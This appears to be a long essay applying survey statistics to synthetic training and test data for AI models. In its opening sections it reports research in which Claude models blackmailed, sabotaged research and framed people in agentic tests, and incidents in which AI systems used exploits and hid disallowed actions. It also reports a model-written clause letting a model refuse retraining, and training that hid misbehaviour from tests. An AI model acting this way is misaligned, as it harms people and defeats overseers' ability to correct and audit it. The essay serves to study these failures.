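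*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) attributes this mostly to a gap in coverage. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all the conduct training consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In the tests, it acted on its own and could send emails. An empty cell in a survey has no respondents, but a language model still acts in situations its training didn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues think it falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including science fiction about dangerous machines. They cite as evidence that Claude misbehaved more often when the test gave the AI another name.

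The researchers first tried to fill the gap directly. Claude generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests, and they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI behaved well. They then tried responses that also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, and finally conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

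| Added training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

Training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation had a surprisingly small effect. Including the reasons for the behaviour made much more difference than showing the behaviour alone. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas while using one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the AI in the conversations takes no action and faces no threat.

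The experts' main contribution was Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. To produce the advice data, Claude wrote requests based on sections of the constitution, drafted answers, then checked each answer against the relevant section and rewrote it. Without the checking and rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no added training. As with the dermatologists' checklists, written principles shaped every record, and most of the benefit came from applying them in detail.

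Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on synthetic documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave admirably. None of the stories dealt specifically with blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Training on both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good responses. The researchers aren't sure which features of the stories mattered, and any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked.

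### Better test scores without better conduct

Training the model on dilemmas like those in the tests did not improve its results on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on the small set of advice conversations gave the best overall result on those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those in its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no training on such dilemmas.

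A model can do well on test-like dilemmas by learning to recognise them. If every training example offers the AI an unethical way to reach its goal, and the AI always declines, the model may learn only to decline in that kind of story. The advice conversations contain no such story, so if training on them improves test results, the model must have learned something more general.

The test also stops being a good measure once the training data resemble it. This is the testing problem from the fourth prediction, in which a biased sample supplies both the training and test records. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on such data risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

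Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the situations described, because the advice data and the test-like dilemmas also differed in how carefully Claude had revised the responses. The large effect of the final rewrite suggests that response quality accounts for much of the difference in results. Applying the same rewriting to both kinds of situation would separate the two effects. The experiments also used mainly Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, so other developers might get different results.

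### How far conduct training carries over

Seven months later, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems used cyber exploits against real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey wrote that Anthropic increasingly needs interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to anticipate how training will shape its models' alignment.

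Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest why this is hard to predict. Training on their advice conversations carried over to different situations, but training on their first set of dilemmas barely carried over to very similar ones. The incidents Lindsey mentions don't show which result is more typical, because a model can misbehave for reasons other than a gap in its conduct training.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides the best evidence that conduct training can carry over widely. In the study, AI agents devised training methods and data for ten problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods reduced each problem on the tests whose scores the agents were trying to improve. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Unlike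 in Kutasov and colleagues' first attempt, the agents worked on several tests at once, which may have favoured methods with broader effects.

The same study weakens the case for expert steering. Twenty-eight experienced researchers, each with up to eight hours, produced methods that did worse than the agents' best. Starting the agents off with the researchers' ideas didn't help either. But every problem in the study had public tests that an agent could use to compare thousands of choices. The automated search in Bhattacharya and colleagues' diabetes study had a similar advantage for representation scores. Experts probably have more to offer where no such test exists, such as for a kind of situation nobody has yet thought to measure.

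Someone also has to check what the generator writes. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes using Claude Opus 5.5 to generate documents that would teach a model to accept retraining even in extreme cases. Claude added an unrequested clause that allowed a model to refuse to carry out changes it found abhorrent. The trained model never consented to objectionable retraining, however many documents he used, although the same method taught it other unintuitive beliefs about itself. This is a single anecdote, and the clause may not be the only cause. The result fits the fourth prediction, because more documents with the same fault would not remove that fault.

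### What a survey weight cannot do

In a weighted survey, the estimate for B depends only on the records from B. Tripling the weight of every A record changes the estimate for the population but leaves B's rate at 60%. Records from A can, however, improve or worsen what a trained model does in B.

Multilevel regression also lets cells influence one another, but the statistician decides which traits they share. Nobody decides this for a large network, and the influence can be unwelcome. When Kutasov and colleagues taught models about the constitution through chats instead of documents, the models recalled it less accurately and made more things up. The researchers suggest that the chats may have taught the models that their assistant character invents answers.

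In Rolf and colleagues' formula for allocating records, a group can benefit from other groups' data, but its own records always help it at least as much. The conduct experiments show the opposite, since 3 million tokens from a different kind of situation matched 85 million from nearly the same one. Even if better writing explains much of this result, a developer can't decide how many records a situation needs by counting those it already has. The developer has to train on some records and measure their effect in other situations.

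### Testing prediction 1: situations as well as groups

The first prediction was that balancing a variable helps only if the variable affects both which records are in the data and what the correct response is. Whether an AI has tools affected which records were in the data, since Anthropic's earlier conduct training almost never included tools. It doesn't affect the correct response, because a harmful request is equally harmful with or without them. Survey theory therefore implies that adding tools to the training examples should make no difference.

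Kutasov and colleagues tried this by taking existing training exercises, keeping the users' requests the same, and adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed. They also made the instructions before each conversation more varied. Models trained on a mixture that included these exercises improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests than models trained on the originals alone. The effect was small, and the varied instructions may have caused some of it, but it goes against the prediction as stated.

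The effect of the AI's name supports the same conclusion. The name changed how often the model sabotaged cancer research, although doing so is wrong whatever the AI is called. In Alloula and colleagues' experiments on images, balancing groups mattered most when the network represented them differently. The same rule seems to apply to situations. A variable needs attention if changing it changes the model's behavior, even if the correct response stays the same.

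Before generating any data, a developer can change one feature of a test at a time and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Experts can suggest features to try, such as the language of a request, the user's profession or the presence of a deadline. If the behaviour changes with a feature that shouldn't matter, the training data probably need more variety in that feature.

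## Testing whether the gap has closed

After adding synthetic records to a cell, a developer needs to test whether the model now works better there. The test requires real cases from that cell, but the developer added synthetic records because real ones were scarce.

*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in medical imaging. A test set may hold only a few dozen scans from a small group, such as women over 80. The margin of error on the model's accuracy for that group is then larger than the bias the test should detect. A shortage of scans from the same group in the training data helps cause the bias.

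### Synthetic test cases

One shortcut is to generate the test cases too. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) proposed this for small groups in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* and reported better estimates of model performance than with real test data alone.

Ibrahim's team found something similar with a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest scans. Ranking age and sex groups by the classifier's performance gave the same order on a synthetic test set as on a real one of 71,037 scans. For the rarest groups, the synthetic set's results were also closer to the large real set's than a smaller real set's were, but for well-covered groups the smaller real set was more accurate. However, the team had trained its generator on 62,829 scans that made up 72% of the pool from which it drew both real test sets. A developer who is short of data would have to train a generator on scans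 from far fewer patients like those in the test.

Synthetic tests can also rank the wrong model first. *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (2026) compared systems that detect objects in drone images. For spotting debris on roads, the same system scored best on synthetic and real images. In a second case, the best system on synthetic images was not the best on real ones, even though both sets of images covered the same eight kinds of object.

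*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) proves that no check computed from synthetic data alone can rule out failure on real data. If some real cases are unlike anything the generator produces, two classifiers can agree on every synthetic case and disagree on all of those real ones, so a synthetic test gives both the same score. The paper demonstrates this with a classifier that was wrong on 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones.

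That classifier was designed to fail, and the theorem doesn't imply that ordinary training would produce one like it. Across a varied set of normally trained models, those with lower error on synthetic images tended to have lower error on real ones. Developers can therefore use a synthetic test to discard weak models early, but they still need real cases to find out whether the gap has closed.

### How many real cases a test needs

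Testing takes fewer cases than training. A test estimates one number, the error rate, and the precision of that estimate depends on the number of test cases, however complicated the model is. Training takes more because the model has to learn many patterns at once. When Ibrahim and colleagues mixed 40,000 synthetic scans with real ones, they needed about 20,000 real scans to beat a classifier trained on the full real data set. A developer who can't collect thousands of records from group B may still be able to collect a few hundred for a test.

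A hundred test cases from B are usually too few. If a model is right on 80 of them, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. If it then scores 85% after augmentation, on a different 100 cases, the standard error of the difference is 5.4 points, which is larger than the gain. Many reported gains from balancing or augmenting data are five points or less, so a test of this size would usually miss them.

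A paired comparison, which tests both models on the same cases, is much more precise because neither model can get easier cases by chance. Suppose the two models differ on only nine of the 100 cases, with the new model right on seven and the old one right on the other two. The gain is still five points, but its standard error is now √((0.09 − 0.05²)/100), or 3.0 points.

The number of cases needed to detect a true gain of δ four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, is

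n = 7.85 × v/δ²,

where v is the variance of the difference on a single case. For the five-point gain, v is 0.0875 with pairing and 0.2875 without. The developer therefore needs 275 cases if both models take the same test, or 903 for each model if they take different ones.

Miller (2024) sets out this method for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* and calculates that detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Correcting an arithmetic error in the example reduces this to about 727, but either number would be hard to collect in a scarce cell.

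Language models add another source of noise, because they can answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports that on a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging over several answers to each problem. Averaging reduces only the randomness in the answers, so it can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

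The usual standard error formulas can also make a small test look more precise than it is. If a model gets all 20 test cases right, they give a standard error of zero, but the true error rate could still be as high as 14%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against these formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases.

Related test cases are another problem, because they can make the usual standard error too small. Miller found that the correct standard error on one reading test was three times the usual figure, because many questions were about the same passage. On a mathematics test that repeats each problem in several languages, it was almost twice the usual figure. A Hausa test made of ten versions of each question would have the same problem. Medical images have it too. The smaller real test set in the COVID-19 study had 16,761 scans from only 187 patients, divided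 among ten groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that a study by Messing found the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations to be 40% to 60% too small.

### Drawing the test set

A developer can draw the test set as a survey statistician would draw a stratified sample. The developer first lists the real cases in each cell, such as all the requests users sent in Hausa during one month, then picks cases from each list at random and records each one's chance of selection. Picking the cases that are easiest to label would bring back the problem of the clinic's mailing list.

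Drawing test cases from each cell separately guarantees enough from B. If 600 test cases were drawn at random from the original 900/100 source, only about 60 would come from B, and the standard error on an accuracy of 80% in B would be 5.2 points. Drawing 300 from each group reduces it to 2.3 points.

The developer should set the test cases aside before training either the generator or the model. Ibrahim's team trained a classifier on 40,000 synthetic scans and then on 585 real ones, and it did better than classifiers trained on the full real data set. But they tested it on the same scans they had used to train the generator, so the synthetic scans may have carried information about the test patients into the classifier. The claim that the method needs only a hundredth of the real data also leaves out the 62,829 real scans used to train the generator.

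Related records should stay on the same side of the split. Oh and colleagues recommend keeping all records from one hospital or neighbourhood together, because a model can otherwise score well by memorising local quirks.

Results by cell show whether B has improved. Estimating how well the model would do in a stated population requires a weighted average. If accuracy is 90% in A and 80% in B, a test with 300 cases from each gives a plain average of 85%, but the weighted average for the 60/40 population is 86%.

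The choice can also affect which model looks better. Oh and colleagues trained another version of their diabetes model with survey weights. It tied with the original on the unweighted test but scored higher on the weighted one, 0.830 against 0.809, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

Showing that B has improved is easier than showing that it has caught up with A. Suppose that, with 300 test cases per group, accuracy is 90% in A and 85% in B after augmentation. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about zero to ten points, so an ordinary test would find no significant difference even though the gap could be as large as ten points. Hou and Wang recommend an equivalence test instead. The developer chooses the largest acceptable gap in advance and claims success only if the whole 90% interval lies within that limit. With a limit of three points, this would take about 540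 cases per group even if both groups scored exactly 90%. Pairing can't help here because the two groups contain different people.

### The difference estimator and prediction-powered inference

Often the developer has plenty of real cases from B but can't afford to have experts label them. The survey difference estimator, which adds a model's average error on a small labelled sample to its average answer over the large set, can then help:

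estimate = (1/N) Σ fⱼ + (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ).

Here f is the model's answer, y is the expert's, N is the number of unlabelled cases and n is the number of labelled ones. Machine learning researchers call the modern version *prediction-powered inference*. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau 2024) applies it to testing AI systems, with a second AI model as the grader.

Suppose the developer has 2,000 real requests from B, and an AI grader judges that the system answered 88% of them correctly. An expert and the AI grader then both grade a separate random sample of 100 answers. The AI grader passes 87 and the expert passes 80. They disagree on 11 answers, nine that only the AI grader passes and two that only the expert passes. The AI grader therefore overestimates accuracy by seven percentage points on average, so the corrected estimate is 81%.

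The grader can be badly biased without biasing the estimate, as long as the 2,000 requests and the 100 graded by experts come from the same population. If the 2,000 requests were synthetic, the estimate would include the generator's errors, and the 100 expert grades could not remove them.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N = 0.105/100 + 0.106/2,000 = 0.0011.

The standard error is therefore 3.3 points instead of 4, so the 100 expert grades give about as much precision as 145 would without the grader. The gain comes from the grader's agreement with the expert. If the grader passed 87% of answers at random, its noise would raise the standard error to 5.3 points, and the 100 grades would give only as much precision as 57 without the grader.

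Tuning prevents this loss. The developer multiplies the grader's answers by a number λ in both terms. At λ = 1, the result is the estimator above, and at λ = 0 it is the plain average of the expert's grades. Hou and Wang derive the best value as

λ = Cov(y, f) / [Var(f) × (1 + n/N)].

The best λ is 0.71 for the grader in the example and zero for the random grader. A λ of 0.71 makes the 100 grades as useful as about 159.

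Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, show how much tuning matters in practice. They used language models to simulate answers to a US diet survey and two opinion questions, then corrected the results with 100 human answers each. In the best case, the models predicted how many calories people ate from descriptions based on each person's earlier answers. Without correction, the estimated average was wrong by 82%. A tuned correction reduced the error to 4% and raised the effective sample size from 100 to about 114. With the same predictions but λ fixed at 1, the effective sample size fell to about 39.

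Every untuned correction in the study lowered the effective sample size, while the average gains from tuning ranged from 1% to 7%, depending on how the researchers simulated the answers. They used fairly small models, such as GPT-4o mini, and better predictions would help more. But Wei and Zhu also found modest gains in two large US surveys. Across 83 outcomes, conventional prediction models raised the effective sample size by about 7% to 12%, and language models raised it by less. Wei and Zhu explain that, with a very large unlabelled set, a predictor that accounts for a share R² of the variation makes n labelled cases worth about n/(1 − R²), so an R² of 10% raises the effective sample size by only 11%. An AI grader may do better than this, because judging a given answer is often easier than predicting a stranger's diet.

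A correction that works for the whole population can still fail in one cell. When Krsteski's team applied one overall correction to the diet survey, the error for men fell from 13.9% to 8.7%, but the error for women rose from 4.6% to 7.3%. A developer who wants to know the accuracy in B therefore needs a labelled sample from B.

Krsteski and colleagues also tested how to divide 1,000 human answers between training the simulator and correcting its estimates. The error was lowest when they used only 200 for training. This result comes from one survey and concerns an estimate rather than a classifier, but it is a reason to keep some scarce records out of training. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) presents a method that adjusts its reliance on the AI grader as evidence comes in and uses only human data if the grader is poor.

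### Signs of failure

One sign that the gap hasn't closed is that the proportions now match but the error in the cell hasn't changed. Alloula and colleagues found this with patients who had medical support devices. These patients made up less than a fifth of the earlier training data for a chest X-ray model, yet adding more images of them brought no improvement. A developer who sees this can add a small batch of new real records. If those help, the synthetic records were probably at fault, and if they don't, scarcity may not have been the problem.

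Comparing the synthetic data more closely with the real data may not reveal the fault. Kulynych and colleagues note that a common check compares every pair of variables. Data can pass this check and still give wrong results in an analysis that depends on three or more variables together.

A second sign that the gap remains is improvement only on synthetic tests. Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, trained models on simulated images to judge which way a satellite is facing, then tested them on photographs of a full mock-up under two kinds of light. Using 28,000 simulated images instead of 4,000 cut the average error on simulated tests from 95 to 78 degrees. On photographs lit by a harsh artificial sun, the error fell only from 117 to 116 degrees. Random guessing would give 126. In an earlier satellite contest that ranked entries on synthetic images,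 the winner's error score was 40 times higher on real photographs, and two other top-ten entries did better on those photographs.

The third sign is that accuracy falls elsewhere. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85% in B but falls from 90% to 87% in A, the weighted average barely moves. A classifier can also get worse overall, as one did when Ibrahim and colleagues added 40,000 synthetic scans to only 500 real ones.

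The gap between groups can also shrink because accuracy fell for the better-served group, so a smaller gap doesn't prove success. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025) found that synthetic X-rays narrowed the gap in missed diagnoses between groups on every data set it examined. To interpret such a result, a developer needs each group's accuracy before and after the synthetic data was added.

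### Completing the test of prediction 4

The fourth prediction was that the right proportions don't fix wrong records inside a cell, that more of the same data reinforces the error, and that tests from the same source don't reveal it. Dolgov's satellite experiment is a good test of all three parts. The simulated images had the right mix of distances and orientations, but the simulator handled reflections and shadows badly. Using seven times as many images barely helped under the harsh light, and the simulated tests didn't reveal the problem.

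The error didn't grow with more data, so "hardens" describes only the models' confidence. Dolgov also had the models give a range of likely orientations, set to contain the true one for 90% of simulated images. The range contained the true orientation for only 9% to 15% of photographs taken under the harsh light. The weakest models avoided this only by giving ranges that covered about half of all possible orientations.

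However, the model could evidently learn something about the satellite's shape even from faulty records, in this case images with the wrong lighting. Dolgov had at first trained only the final part of a network that had already learned from ordinary photographs. Training more of the network on the same 28,000 images cut the error under harsh light from 114 to 88 degrees.

Dolgov then altered the simulated images to imitate harsh sunlight, as an expert might to correct a generator's known fault. When he trained more of the network, this change reduced the error under soft light from 67 to 57 degrees but made no clear difference under harsh light. He needed tests on real photographs to learn that the correction helped under soft light instead of the harsh light he intended it for.

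The experiment did not test the prediction for cases where the real records misrepresent their group, as in the clinic's mailing list example, because Dolgov's faults came from the simulator. A test set drawn from the same mailing list would contain the same bias, so the developer would need to find people from B in some other way.

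## When the target population is not fixed

In the running example, group B makes up 40% of the population throughout, and the only difficulty is finding that figure. Real populations change too, but usually slowly, and a survey has little influence on them. The cases an AI model will handle differ from a census population in four ways:

- When developers train a general-purpose model, they don't know what people will use it for.
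- The uses change after release.
- Some uses change because of the model itself, for example when people stop asking questions it answers badly.
- For conduct, the target is a standard that somebody chose, so there are no true proportions to match.

Survey statisticians have long experience with the first two, because an election poll also describes a population that nobody can list in advance.

### Weighting to a future electorate

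Pollsters want to describe the people who will vote, but nobody knows who they are until election day. They commonly estimate each respondent's chance of voting and multiply that person's weight by it. Suppose adults are 60% group A and 40% group B, and the pollster expects 70% of A and 50% of B to vote. B then makes up 32% of expected voters, and the estimated share of yes answers is 39.7% instead of 42%. This estimate assumes that voters and non-voters in the same group answer alike.

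Different pollsters can reasonably expect different electorates. In September 2016, the *New York Times* gave four groups of analysts the raw data from a Florida poll of 867 people. Gelman, who was in one of the groups, describes the results in *Trump +1 in Florida* (2016). The other three groups put Hillary Clinton ahead by 4, 3 and 1 points, and the newspaper's own pollster had her ahead by 1. Gelman's group had Donald Trump ahead by 1, mainly because it adjusted for party registration. The group expected registered Democrats to make up a smaller share of voters than of the sample, based on the 2012 electorate and likely changes since then.

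Gelman points out that a five-point range in the gap between the candidates is smaller than it seems. The standard deviation of the five estimates is about two points for the gap, or about one point for either candidate's share. The standard error of the gap in a random sample of 867 people is about 3.4 points. The choice of electorate therefore added uncertainty that the usual margin of error leaves out, but less than the sampling did. Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, but a single result can't show that Gelman's group made the best guess about the electorate.

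Polls can also fail because people change their minds. Gallup and other pollsters predicted the wrong winner of the 1948 presidential election, and Caughey and colleagues cite a postmortem that blamed late shifts in opinion more than how the pollsters chose respondents. The *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) by AAPOR, the US association of opinion researchers, found that about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania decided in the final week. They favoured Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. A poll that split these voters evenly would have understated Trump's margin by about four points in Wisconsin and two in the others. Knowing exactly who would vote wouldn't have fixed this, because the error was in people's answers, not in the mix of people polled.

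### What new proportions can fix

A change in the population mix is easy to correct. If B's share rises from 40% to 70%, the statistician needs no new interviews. The weights become 0.33 for A and 7 for B, and the estimate rises from 42% to 51% (0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60%). The effective sample size falls from 500 to 200, because the same 100 people now represent 70% of the population.

The new estimate is right only if the rates within A and B have stayed the same. Suppose B grew because of newcomers who answer like members of A. The population is then 30% A, 40% original members of B and 30% newcomers. The true share of yes answers is still 42%, so the new estimate is nine points too high.

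Organisations that survey the same panel of people repeatedly update the weights when new population figures appear. They also recruit new members, because weighting cannot represent newcomers to the population if the panel includes none of them.

A model that predicts A and B separately needs no correction for the new mix, but it predicts 60% for newcomers whose true rate is 30%. A developer with a flexible model therefore needs to watch for changes within cells more than changes in the sizes of the cells.

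### Published figures on chatbot use

The closest thing to a census of chatbot requests is the usage data that AI companies publish. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million randomly chosen conversations. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. Work messages more than tripled, but other messages grew much faster.

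A developer who had matched training data to the June 2024 figures would have been 20 points off a year later. The shift came mainly from changes within cohorts of users who joined at about the same time. A perfect forecast of how many people from each cohort would be using ChatGPT in 2025 would therefore have missed most of it. In polling, the closer parallel is voters changing their minds, rather than a change in turnout.

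The mix of uses can change noticeably within a few months. Anthropic's March *Economic Index report* (2026) compared Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Coursework fell partly because students in some countries were on holiday in February. An influx of casual users also changed the mix, and that effect could last. A developer who treated the February figures as a stable target would be treating a temporary drop in coursework as part of a lasting change.

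Usage figures for one product may not apply to another. Programming accounted for 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in Chatterji and colleagues' data, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier study they cite. Part of the difference is that the Claude figure excludes conversations unrelated to work, but Chatterji and colleagues think the two products also attract different users.

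The data also have gaps because Chatterji and colleagues excluded business accounts, users who said they were under 18, people who weren't logged in, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. A company building a tutor for schoolchildren would find almost nothing in the data about its users.

Classification is another source of error, because nobody can sort a million conversations by hand. A later study with the same title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Its researchers checked their classifier of work, coursework and personal use against 194 conversations labelled by hand. Agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier of users' intentions reached only 0.55, and when it labelled a conversation as people expressing themselves, it was right 35% of the time. If such a classifier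 put 10% of all conversations in that category, the true share would be 3.5% plus any cases it had missed.

Despite these problems, usage data are improving as a source of control totals. Anthropic's June 2026 report uses conversation samples frequent enough to show hourly patterns and gives its results by month, so a developer can tie a target to a specific month and update it later.

What people do with a chatbot may also depend on the chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that writing made up 54% of conversations in November 2023, but that users later turned more to personal and reflective topics. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that individual users began with a narrow set of topics and gradually added sensitive ones, such as health and mental health. Better models or users' growing familiarity with them could explain these changes, and neither study separates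 the two.

### When a model changes its own population

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of predictions that affect what they predict. In one example, a bank's model predicts that a loan applicant has a high risk of default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Write θ for the model's parameters, ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on a case z, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases after the model's release. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the cases that follow its own release:

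PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the distribution that followed its release, so retraining on new data would produce the same model.

For example, suppose half of a bank's applicants have a risky financial record and half have a safe one. Before the bank uses a model, 70% of the risky applicants and 30% of the safe ones default. Once the bank uses a model, each percentage point a prediction is above 50% raises the actual default rate by a quarter of a point, and each point below lowers it by the same amount.

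A model trained on the old data predicts that 70% of risky applicants will default, but 75% now do. The bank retrains the model to predict 75%, and the default rate rises to 76.25%. After a few more rounds, the prediction and the rate both settle at 76.7%. The table gives the results for risky applicants, and those for safe applicants mirror them.

| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
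|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on old data | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's prediction is ten points too high, but its squared error is the lowest because it raises the default rate to 80%, and outcomes are easier to predict the closer they are to certain. The model is optimal only in terms of the loss, and risky applicants would be better off with either of the other models.

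Retraining converges only if the population reacts weakly enough. In the bank example, each round leaves a quarter of the previous distance to the stable point. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, in general, each round multiplies the distance by at most εβ/γ. Here ε measures how strongly the cases respond to a change in the model, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. If εβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable point.

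If people react too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining may never settle. For example, if all drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a jam there and take it when the app predicts clear traffic, every forecast will be wrong. A model retrained on the latest traffic will then switch between the two predictions forever.

Reaching a stable point doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. The developer might not notice, because a stable model is by definition the best fit to the data it produces. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly argues that this data cannot show that a stable model isn't optimal.

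The same process can keep a scarce group scarce. Suppose the potential users of a medical chatbot are 60% group A and 40% group B. The chatbot works well for group A, and 90% of them keep using it, but only 50% of group B do. Group B then makes up 27% of the remaining users. A developer who matches the next training set to the usage logs will set group B's share too low, which may drive away more of them. To break the cycle, the developer needs figures from outside the product, such as how many people speak each language and have a phone.

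Some users also react to a model on purpose. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that the theory covers adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an input to get a different result from a model. Suppose a developer adds synthetic examples of harmful requests to train a filter. If the filter works, people who want to get past it will try other wordings, which makes the examples less representative.

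### Training on a model's own output

Synthetic records can create a feedback loop when people publish model output on the web and developers collect it as training data for later models. The survey equivalent would be interviewing respondents who were made up for last year's survey.

Suppose a generator learns B's rate of yes answers from 100 real records and produces 100 new ones. A second generator learns from those, and so on for ten rounds. Each time, the developer can either replace the old records with the new ones or keep both. The table shows the standard error of the rate after ten rounds. The last column shows the bias that builds up if every generator also overstates the rate by one point.

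| Records used | Standard error | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real records, no generator | 4.9 points | None |
| Replace the records each round | 15.8 points | 10 points |
| Keep all records and add 100 each round | 6.1 points | 2 points |

If the developer replaces the old records each round, chance errors accumulate until every record gives the same answer. Unusual people disappear early. Someone who is unique among the 100 records has a 37% chance of no counterpart in the next 100. If the developer keeps all the records, the standard error never exceeds about 6.3 points. The bias still grows, but more and more slowly, because old records dilute a generator's fault without removing it.

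Researchers call severe decay of this kind *model collapse*. The clearest cases come from experiments in which each model trained mostly or only on the previous model's output. Keeping real data in the mixture slows or prevents collapse. Kang and colleagues' pretraining experiments covered only one round, but the share of real text mattered there too.

Expert review can slow the decay by removing faulty records, but an expert's bias also accumulates. If each generator learns only from the records accepted in the previous round, the expert in the earlier example, who rejected half of B's "no" records, would double the odds of a "yes" in each round. B's rate of "yes" answers would rise from 60% to 75%, then 86%, then 92%.

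### Preparing for an unknown mix

When a developer can't predict the mix of users, one option is to train a model that works for many mixes. This matters for medical risk scores, because many hospitals use scores developed elsewhere and can't retrain them. *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts* (Kern, Kim and Zhou, 2024) gives the example of the Framingham score for heart disease, which overestimates risk in Asian populations.

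Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, propose training one predictor, p(x), on labelled data from a source population, then averaging its predictions over unlabelled cases from any target population. This avoids the need for a new set of weights for each target. They call a predictor *universally adaptable* if, for any target, its error is at most slightly larger than the error from weighting the source data to that target.

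The method relies on a link between weights and prediction errors. Let w(x) be the weight that makes the source data match a target. The error in the estimated average for the target is then

E[w(x) × (y − p(x))],

averaged over the source population. The target affects this expression only through w. An algorithm can therefore search a large collection of possible weights for one that makes the error large, correct the predictor there, and repeat until it finds none. If the true weights for some future target are in the collection, the error for that target will be small.

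In the running example, a model that predicts 33% for everyone is right on average in the source data. But its prediction for B is 27 points too low, so its errors are large under any weights that favour B. Correcting these errors leads to separate predictions of 60% for B and 30% for everyone else. The average prediction is then 42% if B makes up 40% of the target and 51% if B makes up 70%, with no further training.

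The guarantee depends on three conditions. The link between inputs and outcomes must be the same in the source and the target, so the method fails for the newcomers who joined B but answer like A. The user must have a sample of unlabelled cases from the target. Some function in the collection must also come close to the true weights. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) extends the theory to weaker assumptions but still finds that success depends on how well the collection represents the change in population.

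Kern and colleagues note that a perfect predictor would not need this method. The method helps because real models have flaws that an overall score can hide. In Ye and Li's simulations, random forests often had a lower overall error than a linear model but could have a larger bias within groups. Robustness can also reduce efficiency, as Kern and colleagues found that specialised methods used the data more efficiently when the population stayed the same.

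Scarce cells are the hardest to protect, because errors measured on a few records are mostly due to chance. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives small groups less influence in its measure of how well a model's probabilities match outcomes across groups. This makes the measure more reliable, but it may miss a moderate problem in a group of 100.

### Training for the worst-off group

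Another option is to choose the model with the lowest loss in its worst group. The average loss over any mix of the groups can't exceed the loss in the worst one, so this limits the harm from an unexpected mix.

Suppose a model must predict one probability for everyone in the running example, and the loss is the squared error.

| Prediction | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|
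| 42%, best for the 60/40 mix | 0.224 | 0.272 | 0.244 |
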